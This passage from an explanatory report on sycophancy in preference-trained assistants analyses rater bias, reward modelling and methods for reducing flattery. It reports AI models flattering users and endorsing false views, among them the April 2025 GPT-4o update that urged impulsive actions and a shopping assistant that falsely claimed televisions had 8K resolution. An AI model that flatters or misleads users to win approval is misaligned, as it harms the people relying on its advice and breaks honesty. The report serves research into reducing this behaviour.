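In the worked example, the penalty is ½ · ln(e²/e), or 0.5. Agreement and correction then both receive a reward of 0.5, and the model goes back to agreeing 40% of the time. This penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement, so the model keeps as much as possible of what raters taught it about other qualities. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts, which prevents an increase on average.

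To apply the penalty during training, the company needs a detector for answers that endorse the user's view, and it needs to know that the view is false. The detector is difficult to build because users often only hint at their views, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

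For advice, the second requirement is the bigger problem. A company can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but not whether a particular user should resign. If it penalized agreement regardless of the facts, the assistant would learn to argue with people who were right. The penalty also only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so any that the base model already had would remain.

### The GPT-4o update

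OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so their exact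 contribution is unknown.

The explanation does fit the theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, correction leads by 0.35. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.1, and further training increases sycophancy. Changing the weights can therefore reverse which behavior training favors. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most bias.

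OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy. It released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it liked it. In effect, OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check was unlikely to reveal problems caused by the training.

### Does flattery begin before this stage?

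Recent work suggests that preference training is only part of the explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three different tests. After training on examples of helpful dialogue, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In a test of flattery in personal advice, one model, OLMo 3, scored 53% after pretraining, 84% after the example dialogues and 88% after preference training.

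This is consistent with the theorem, which allows agreement to fall as well as rise. If reward models favour agreement on only 30% to 40% of prompts, preference training could easily have mixed effects on average. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in all three models' preference data were, by an internal measure, more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example dialogues as preference comparisons, and the examples were about as sycophantic.

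Different types of sycophancy can also arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that every pretrained model they tested already shifted toward a claim placed in the prompt. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objected came mostly from later training. In one family of models, this tendency peaked after training on example dialogues and fell after preference training, while in another it grew at every stage. Both studies relied mainly on small models, and commercial assistants trained on their own users' reactions may behave differently.

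### Why rivals end up with the same habit

Meta, like OpenAI, has trained a model on its users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers users would mark with a heart. Giving this prediction more weight in training increased hearts by 28% in a live test. The assistant became more positive and bubbly, and when the prediction was weighted too heavily, it learned to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues did not measure agreement with users' opinions, so this is evidence about tone and not about λ. But there is a clear commercial incentive to train for hearts, because new users who gave more of them were also more likely to keep using the product.

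Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the eleven models mentioned earlier affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote much of the example dialogue used to train the models they studied, so a new model could learn flattery from an older one even if its developer never collected any ratings.

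But companies don't need to share any data for their models to learn to agree with users. Suppose two companies use different raters and training methods. One company's base model agrees with a user's false view 30% of the time, its reward gap in favour of agreement is 0.3, and β is 2. The other's starts at 50%, with a gap of 0.6 and a β of 1. After training, agreement rises to 44% in the first model and 65% in the second. Both models will agree with the user more often as long as both companies' rewards favour agreement.

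## Do more varied raters make a model flatter less?

Recruiting raters from more countries, age groups and political camps may well make a model's opinions less lopsided. Whether it also makes the model flatter less depends on why raters like agreeable answers, and whose questions the answers they judge respond to.

### What a balanced pool cancels

Suppose a rater's liking for an answer has three parts: the answer's quality, its fit with the rater's own opinion, and a taste for answers that agree with the person asking. For the resignation question, let y be +1 if the answer says "resign" and −1 if it says "stay". Let o be the rater's opinion and s the asker's, on the same scale. The rater's score is then

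q + a·o·y + b·s·y

where q is quality, a is how much raters care about their own opinion and b is how much they like to see the asker agreed with. A rater who would never resign without another job may still find a supportive answer kinder, which makes b positive.

If raters judge other people's questions and half of them favour each side, the middle term averages out to zero, but the last term remains because everyone who rates a given question sees the same asker. The table shows how far "resign" leads "stay" in the raters' average score, assuming a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and answers of equal quality.

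| Who rates the answers | Asker wants to resign | Asker wants to stay | Fixed lean in the scores | Movement toward the asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who would all resign | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Outsiders, evenly split | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The askers themselves | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Balancing the outside raters removes the lean but doesn't change the movement. When people rate answers in their own conversations, o and s are the same opinion, so the two terms merge into (a + b)·s·y and the movement is six times as large. Recruiting askers from every country wouldn't reduce it, because each asker rewards agreement with their own view. The resulting scores would still show no lean toward either side.

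Real training only approximates this average, because a reward model learns from pooled choices, not from the scores behind them. With evenly split outsiders, half would choose the agreeing answer 77% of the time and the other half 31%, which makes 54% overall and a reward gap of 0.16 instead of 0.2. If the raters cared four times as much about their own opinions, the gap would fall to about 0.01, because nearly everyone would vote for their own side. This would do little to reduce flattery, because small differences in quality would shrink by about the same factor. The reward model would learn less about everything, and the balance between quality and agreement would hardly change.

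More varied raters could still reduce flattery if groups differ in b, the taste for agreement. Groups that see bluntness as considerate may have a lower b, and adding them to the pool would lower the average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the social penalty for disagreeing varies across cultures, though their own test messages were all in English. If such raters helped, it would be because they prefer candour, and a company could recruit for that preference directly, whatever the raters' nationality or politics.

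### What raters reward in three collections

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta provide the most detailed evidence on how much raters like agreement. In their October 2026 study, an AI grader first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, with further labels for religious or moral convictions and for personal experiences that nobody can check. It then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and uses both results to decide whether to flag the reply as inappropriate agreement. The grader was stricter than the human labelers in the test described earlier, where all 24 disagreements were replies that it flagged and most of the humans did not.

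The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of the three collections, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and graded the 41,783 cases that contained a claim. They then checked how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
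| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in Community Alignment. The gap was also smallest in Community Alignment with two other AI graders.

A good part of this preference is for agreement with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. On invalid claims about morality or other people, it was +3.4, +23.4 and −2.3 respectively. So Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement most strongly where the answer should have objected, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in those cases.

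The gaps are much smaller for replies that the grader flagged. Preferred answers were 2.3 points more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points less likely, respectively, to challenge a user who was right. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected. But training may not distinguish between the two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded.

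In Chatbot Arena, votes also depended on whether users seemed to want criticism. On valid claims, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points when they had signalled that they didn't want criticism, and by 13.4 points when they had invited it. When they had invited criticism of a wrong claim, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points, which suggests that people can reward candour in their own conversations if they were looking for it.

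### Did diversity make the difference?

Community Alignment has the most international raters of the three collections and the smallest preference for agreement. The collections also differ in several other ways, so this does not show that having more international raters caused the smaller preference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the Community Alignment dataset. A data-labelling platform hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They went through training and attention tests and made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. By contrast, 115 people supplied all 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, so the habits of a few prolific raters could have strongly affected that dataset.

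The raters' roles differed too. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request, while Chatbot Arena's voters had written it themselves. Community Alignment's raters judged answers to both fixed prompts and their own, and they wrote every prompt after the first turn. The algebra predicts that raters will prefer agreement more on their own prompts than on the fixed ones, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

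The candidate answers may matter most. Developers usually get them by running a model several times on the same prompt, which tends to produce nearly identical answers. For Community Alignment, Meta told one model to write several answers at once that represented diverse values, and added one ordinary answer in the first turn. A user who mentions a bereavement might get one reply that draws on religious faith and another that doesn't, both equally comforting. A choice between them reveals the rater's values but not whether they prefer agreeable answers. This would help explain why the answers in 70% of the pairs were equally agreeable, but not why raters chose the more agreeable answer in so few of the rest.

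A partial check counts against nationality as the explanation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only the English-language part of Community Alignment, the gap shrank to +0.7 points, although the other two collections are also effectively in English. Among American raters alone, the gap was positive for seven combinations of subject and validity and negative for nine. These raters preferred more agreeable answers to invalid factual claims by 10 points, but less agreeable answers to contested claims about the user's own character or abilities by 14 points. If the mix of countries were suppressing a general preference for agreement, that preference should reappear in a single country's ratings, but it does so only for some combinations. The American raters could still be more varied than HH-RLHF's 115 crowdworkers, so the check doesn't rule out diversity within a country as the explanation.

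Zhang and colleagues' other experiments show that varied raters can do little unless the answers they judge also vary. In a separate survey, the polling company YouGov asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, to choose among answers that the researchers had written to express different values. People's choices varied widely in every country. The English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The researchers then tried to train models toward each of four sets of values. When the candidate answers were ordinary ones, even from 21 different models, the trained model beat the original little more often than chance. It won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons when the candidates were deliberately varied answers from a single model.

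The same limit should apply to flattery. If all four candidate answers endorse a plan to resign, even the bluntest rater can't reward a warning. Developers could therefore address flattery without changing their raters, by making sure each set of answers includes a well-argued disagreement.

### A varied pool judging its own conversations

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a collection of ratings that fits the worst row of the table. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. In Britain and the United States, they matched samples of about 300 people each to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and they ran 33 smaller national studies to cover the other regions. The full sample still skews white, Western and educated.

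Each PRISM participant was asked to hold six conversations on subjects they chose, including two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The researchers gave no guidance on what a good answer was. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. PRISM's raters are far more varied than most, but they were all judging replies to their own opinions.

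Before starting, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, but such ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice, 946 of them from PRISM, and found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's premise. This suggests that raters like warmth and tact, which may or may not come with agreement.

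In *PRISM-X*, the closest thing to a training experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization to train a small Llama model on the pooled PRISM ratings, and a second version that also learned a separate profile for each participant. Then 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the Llama model without this training, and a version that received a description of the user in its prompt.

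An AI grader scored every conversation for sycophancy from 1 to 10. The two models trained on PRISM averaged half a point more than the other two. The rise over the original model alone was somewhat smaller, because the version with the description in its prompt scored lowest. Among answers of similar length, warmth and detail, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy. They also ranked the model trained on pooled ratings first more often than the original, with odds 1.6 times as high.

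So a varied pool can make a model more sycophantic when its members judge their own conversations. *PRISM-X* doesn't show whether a narrow pool would have increased sycophancy even more, because the researchers didn't train a model on one. The grader scored flattery and reluctance to disagree in general, without comparing a model's answers to users with opposite views, so the result doesn't give a value for λ.

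Companies might simulate a varied pool of raters instead of paying for one. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile and stated preferences. When shown the participant's own four conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40% of the time. By comparison, the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated raters therefore captured people's variety imperfectly, and they rewarded sycophancy at least as much as the real raters did.

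### Experts, outsiders and hindsight

If recruiting more kinds of people doesn't change b, a company can instead change what raters know or how they are related to the asker. Outsiders are the obvious choice, since they reduce the movement toward the asker from 1.2 to 0.2 in the worked example. Cheng and colleagues found that users clearly prefer an AI that validates them unconditionally, which is a reason to have someone else rate the answers. A company could also hide the asker's opinion from the outsiders, while leaving it in the message that the model answers, so that they can't reward the model for saying what the asker hopes to hear. But this would also hide some legitimate information from the raters, such as how unhappy the asker is at work.

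Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for raters' bias. Raters may share a user's misconception, and supportive answers may seem kinder. Experts are less likely to share the misconception, but a doctor or careers adviser may feel the pull of kindness as much as anyone. Expertise also helps less with a question like whether to resign, where the adviser knows the job market but not the person. No known training experiment compares either experts or outsiders with ordinary users as raters and then measures sycophancy.

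Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rater who judges advice on the spot is judging a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the assistant can make that prediction more favorable by sounding optimistic. As a remedy, they experiment with delaying feedback until the rater has been shown what happened next.

In the main test, a simulated shopper questioned an assistant that could see the specifications of three products, then chose one or bought nothing. A product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. A larger Llama model played the shopper and rated the assistant. When it gave the rating straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but the shoppers' true results fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant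 trained this way told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of those on offer had 8K resolution, when none did. When the simulated shopper learned whether the purchase met its needs before giving a rating, satisfaction and true results rose together, and the assistant said that no television qualified.

The method doesn't need a perfect forecast, because the simulated outcome of buying a television doesn't depend on how the assistant described it. The assistant therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on real people, who made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the version trained on hindsight. That version also did better on a general benchmark that includes sycophancy, even though it was trained only on shopping.

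Hindsight is the most promising of these changes because it changes why raters like agreeable answers. It is also the hardest to apply to personal advice. Someone who resigns may not know for a year whether it was a good idea, and never finds out what staying would have been like. A company would have to simulate that year with a model, which might predict good results for whatever the user wanted. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about agreement with a user's views, because the shopping assistants exaggerated products to shoppers who had stated a need, not an opinion.

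### Pressure that doesn't come from raters

Even a perfect pool of raters would leave other sources of flattery. Many developers now use an AI judge with written criteria for some of the work that raters used to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested criteria based on 20 pleasant values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. They had Claude write a marking scheme for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

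For each value, they trained one small Llama model with a scheme that emphasized it and another with a scheme that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models showed inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies and the second in 36.9%. This gap was consistent across all 20 values and had grown throughout training. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a badly worded scheme can teach flattery without any human rater, but not how often companies write such schemes.

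Yang and colleagues found that models also learn flattery from example dialogues, before raters are involved. A company that wants varied human influence on its model should therefore care who writes the dialogues as well as who rates the answers.

Other pressure to flatter comes after training, when someone uses the assistant. The 6.97-point rise that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured with a matching user profile is an average over 14 models, whose individual rises ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect. The added effect of the right profile fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. Invented users reveal their characters more plainly than real ones, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. A better rater pool might produce a model that is less affected by profiles,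 but the differences among models suggest that companies also have other ways to reduce the effect.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical models on different rater pools and then measured their sycophancy. Such an experiment would need at least four models trained from the same base. Two would learn from a narrow pool, say people of one country and one political camp, and two from a varied one. Within each pair, one model would learn from ratings by people outside the conversation and the other from ratings that askers gave in their own conversations. Everything else would stay the same, including the instructions, the number of comparisons, and the sets of answers, which would always include a good answer on each side. The researchers would then ask every model each new question twice, with the user leaning a different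 way each time, and calculate d and λ.

If the algebraic argument is right, using a varied pool will reduce d and using outsiders will reduce λ. If λ were lower with outsiders from a varied pool than with outsiders from a narrow one, that would mean groups differ in their taste for agreement, and the researchers could then look for the people who have the least of it. A fifth model, trained on ratings that outsiders gave after learning how things turned out, would test the effect of hindsight on the same scale.

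Part of this is possible with existing data. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers could train one model on the American ratings and another on an equal number from all five countries, using the same prompts and answers. They would need to repeat each training run several times because any difference between the two models could be small. Where Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy, the average increase was only about 4 points, and the difference between two rater pools could easily be smaller.

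## Can a reward model keep disagreement instead of averaging it away?

Varied raters often disagree, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which can't show how they disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that advises resigning and 40 prefer one that advises staying. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first answer scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the second. That gap implies a 60/40 split, but it could mean that all 100 raters lean slightly toward resigning, or that 60 feel strongly one way and 40 just as strongly the other.

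Most of the disagreement disappears in the next step, when training pushes the assistant toward high scores. If the base model gives each answer half the time, the trained assistant's odds of giving the majority's answer are (60/40)^β, where β is again the pressure to earn reward.

| Pressure (β) | Majority's answer, 60/40 split | Majority's answer, 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% |
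| 5 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer turns a 60/40 split among raters into 100/0. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this amplification of majority views "preference collapse", a term from earlier work. They add that many datasets keep only the majority's choice, so a 60/40 split is already 100/0 when training starts. A developer could hold β at 1, which happens to reproduce the raters' split here, but that would also weaken everything else the raters taught the model, such as a preference for true answers.

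### Reward learning as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, ordinary reward learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. In their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) single out Borda count as the most notable voting rule that preference training follows without its designers intending it.

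Under this rule, the answers a company shows raters can decide whether the reward model favours flattery. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to someone who plans to resign: one that agrees, a polite correction and a rude correction. Sixty raters rank them in that order. The other 40 put the polite correction first, the rude one second and agreement last. Agreement beats each correction by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. The polite correction gets 40% against agreement and 100% against the rude one, so it wins with an average of 70%, even though most raters prefer agreement. Without the rude answer in the data, agreement would win.

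Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the model learns to leave it out. Yet mentioning the grant would barely bother the majority and could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. The same could happen with flattery if most people mildly enjoy it and a few act on it and lose their savings. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone.

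### Giving each answer a range of scores

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a whole distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It estimates the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b as

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Another version, which they call categorical, sets up a ladder of possible scores and learns a probability for each rung.

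Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They mixed the two sets and hid which was which. The mean-and-spread version still detected the conflict between them. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when it learned from the mixture.

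Detecting the conflict didn't by itself make the scores safer. The researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful help, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The ordinary model did so 25% of the time. The categorical model did so 32% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by their average predicted score, but only 13% when they used the bottom 1% of predicted scores, roughly what the harshest judges would give. With that second ranking, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

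Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address a weakness in models that predict a mean and a spread. Multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves the predicted choices exactly as they were, so comparisons alone can't settle how large the spread is. Their solution is to add two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal curve that match the probabilities of passing, then

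σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale. An answer that scores above 4 84% of the time and above 7 50% of the time has a mean of 7 and a spread of 3. Another that scores above 4 98% of the time and above 7 16% of the time has a mean of about 6 and a spread of about 1. The first answer ranks higher in an ordinary ranking by mean. The second ranks higher in a cautious ranking by tenth percentile, where it scores about 4.7 and the first scores about 3.2.

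Fang and colleagues trained small Llama reward models on four datasets in which raters disagreed. On the benchmark RewardBench, versions trained on MultiPref, one of these datasets, chose the better answer 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 72% for an ordinary reward model and 73% for one with a spread but no thresholds. Gains on a second benchmark were smaller, and some versions did slightly worse than the ordinary model. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, more cautious rankings led to better picks, although the researchers measured quality with another reward model.

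It is less clear that the improvement comes from representing disagreement. Multiplying all the means and spreads by ten doesn't change which answer ranks highest, even under a cautious ranking. The threshold labels also added new information, since the researchers derived them from another reward model or an AI judge. If that judge rates flattering answers too highly, the labels will have the same bias.

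### Several reward models, weighted like the raters

Halpern and colleagues train a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of raters who prefer it. Formally, its error is the average of

(p̂ − p)²

where p is the raters' share and p̂ the ensemble's. For a 60/40 split, a single model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can bring it to zero.

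Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, and so intractable in general, but the researchers prove that a good approximation needs few models. The number required for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Their training procedure adds one model at a time and readjusts all the weights after each addition. The first model learns from the raters' vote shares, and the next learns from the first one's errors.

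They tried this on four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models instead of human votes. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than any single model with a fixed ranking could achieve, and adding models beyond about six helped little. A fixed ranking is fairly easy to beat, though, because it can't represent any disagreement. The models in an ensemble did rank answers differently from one another. Halpern and colleagues didn't train assistants with the ensembles, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) observes that few papers have tried to match a model's actual outputs to the spread of human values.

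A different approach protects whichever group of raters is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one version, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. Ordinary training looks for the assistant with the highest average score. This kind of training looks for

max over assistants of (min over groups of the group's average score)

Suppose 70 raters give agreement a score of 1 and the other 30 give it 0, while the 70 give a tactful correction 0.5 and the 30 give it 0.9. Agreement has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.62. But the lowest group score is 0 for agreement and 0.5 for the correction, so if the assistant must give one answer, a rule that maximizes the lowest group score chooses the correction. This works only if the developer has grouped raters by how much they value candour. If the groups are men and women, or two political parties, and most people in each enjoy agreement, flattery will score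 well in every group.

### What happens when training uses every rating

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on handling disagreement, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in all. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were vile. On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

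Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 21% lower odds of giving a higher stereotyping rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 28% higher odds for sensitivity. For Black participants compared with white ones, those odds were 44% and 58% higher. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than people aged 18 to 30 of rating an answer as more helpful. But people within the same group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement on toxicity within groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a rule that protects demographic groups would miss much of the disagreement.

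The researchers then trained seven small open models by direct preference optimization, using five methods for handling conflicting toxicity ratings. An AI grader scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

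Using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but averaging did almost as well, with no significant difference between the two. People cite the 53% result in support of preserving disagreement, though the experiment is better evidence against majority voting, and especially against discarding every contested answer, than for recording who disagreed. Using every rating also gave the models more training examples. Each model was trained with the ordinary method, so it still had a single way of behaving.

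Toxicity is also a poor proxy for flattery. Ali and colleagues defined it as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on a group, and a flattering answer normally contains none of these. If raters read a blunt correction as disrespect, training against toxicity could make an assistant more agreeable.

### Seventy raters who like agreement

There seems to be no published test of these methods on flattery, but an example can show what they might do. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer an assistant that agrees with the user and 30 prefer one that corrects the user. With a single score and a β of 5, the assistant agrees 99% of the time. A user who asked five such assistants would have about a 7% chance of hearing at least one correction.

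Now suppose each company trains a calibrated ensemble of ten equally weighted reward models, seven of which favour agreement, and turns each one into an assistant. If a company picks one of the ten at random for every question, the user hears a correction 30% of the time. Someone who asks five companies hears at least one correction 83% of the time, if the companies draw independently. Most answers still flatter the user, but the user can now see that the advisers disagree.

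Halpern and colleagues list two other ways to use an ensemble. A company can show users the answers from all the models together, though users can still pick the most pleasant one. It can also let users choose the model that suits them. If the 70 people who like agreement choose a flatterer and the 30 who like correction choose a corrector, the ensemble matches the population perfectly, but the flattery goes to the people most receptive to it. Under random selection, each of those 70 people would have a 97% chance of hearing at least one correction in ten questions, whereas with the model they chose they hear none. More than 70% of real users might prefer agreement, since people who judge answers to their own questions have more reason to reward it.

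The ensemble may not contain a model that consistently corrects users. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many different mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares. Three of ten models might correct users on every question, or all ten might each correct them on a different 30% of questions. Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated, but in the second, every model flatters users some of the time. To tell these cases apart, a company would need to know which votes came from the same rater, information that pairwise calibration is designed to do without.

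### When a split is a useful warning

A developer can also treat disagreement as a reason for caution and subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that divide raters. Suppose raters who like agreement score a flattering answer 1, other raters score it 0, and everyone scores a tactful correction 0.6. Suppose also that the penalty is one standard deviation of an answer's scores.

| Raters who like agreement | Average score for flattery | Standard deviation | Score after penalty |
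|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

Without the penalty, flattery scores higher than the correction in every row. With it, the correction scores higher until 90% of raters like agreement, where the two tie, and beyond that flattery scores higher again. Disagreement among raters therefore gives the least warning where the bias is most widespread. If all raters liked agreement to the same degree, it would raise every score equally and add no spread, so even a model that learned the complete distribution of scores could not detect the bias.

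The penalty also works only if there is an answer that nearly everyone can accept. If the only alternative is a blunt correction that the 30 score 1 and the 70 score 0, it divides raters exactly as much as the flattery does, so both answers lose 0.46 and the flattery still scores higher. Even when the penalty works, it may favour answers that offend nobody because they say very little, such as advice to think carefully and talk to someone you trust.

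Existing data don't show which situation companies are in. More agreeable answers win 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This could mean that 59% of raters reliably prefer agreement, in which case a penalty on rater disagreement could have a large effect, or that every rater has the same slight preference for it, in which case the penalty would have almost none. Researchers could find out by checking whether the same raters consistently choose the agreeable answer.

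### What if the minority is wrong?

Some disagreement is error. If 30 of 100 raters believe that muscle turns into fat, a perfectly calibrated ensemble will give that false belief a 30% share, whereas a majority vote would have removed it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can't separate errors from differences in values either, because it treats both as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input.

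The usual reply is that voting shows which answer is less popular, not which is wrong. If 60 of 100 raters share a misconception, majority voting records only the misconception, and the 40 correct answers disappear from the data. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a single score can't show whether an answer lost because it was wrong or lost despite being acceptable. Its example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

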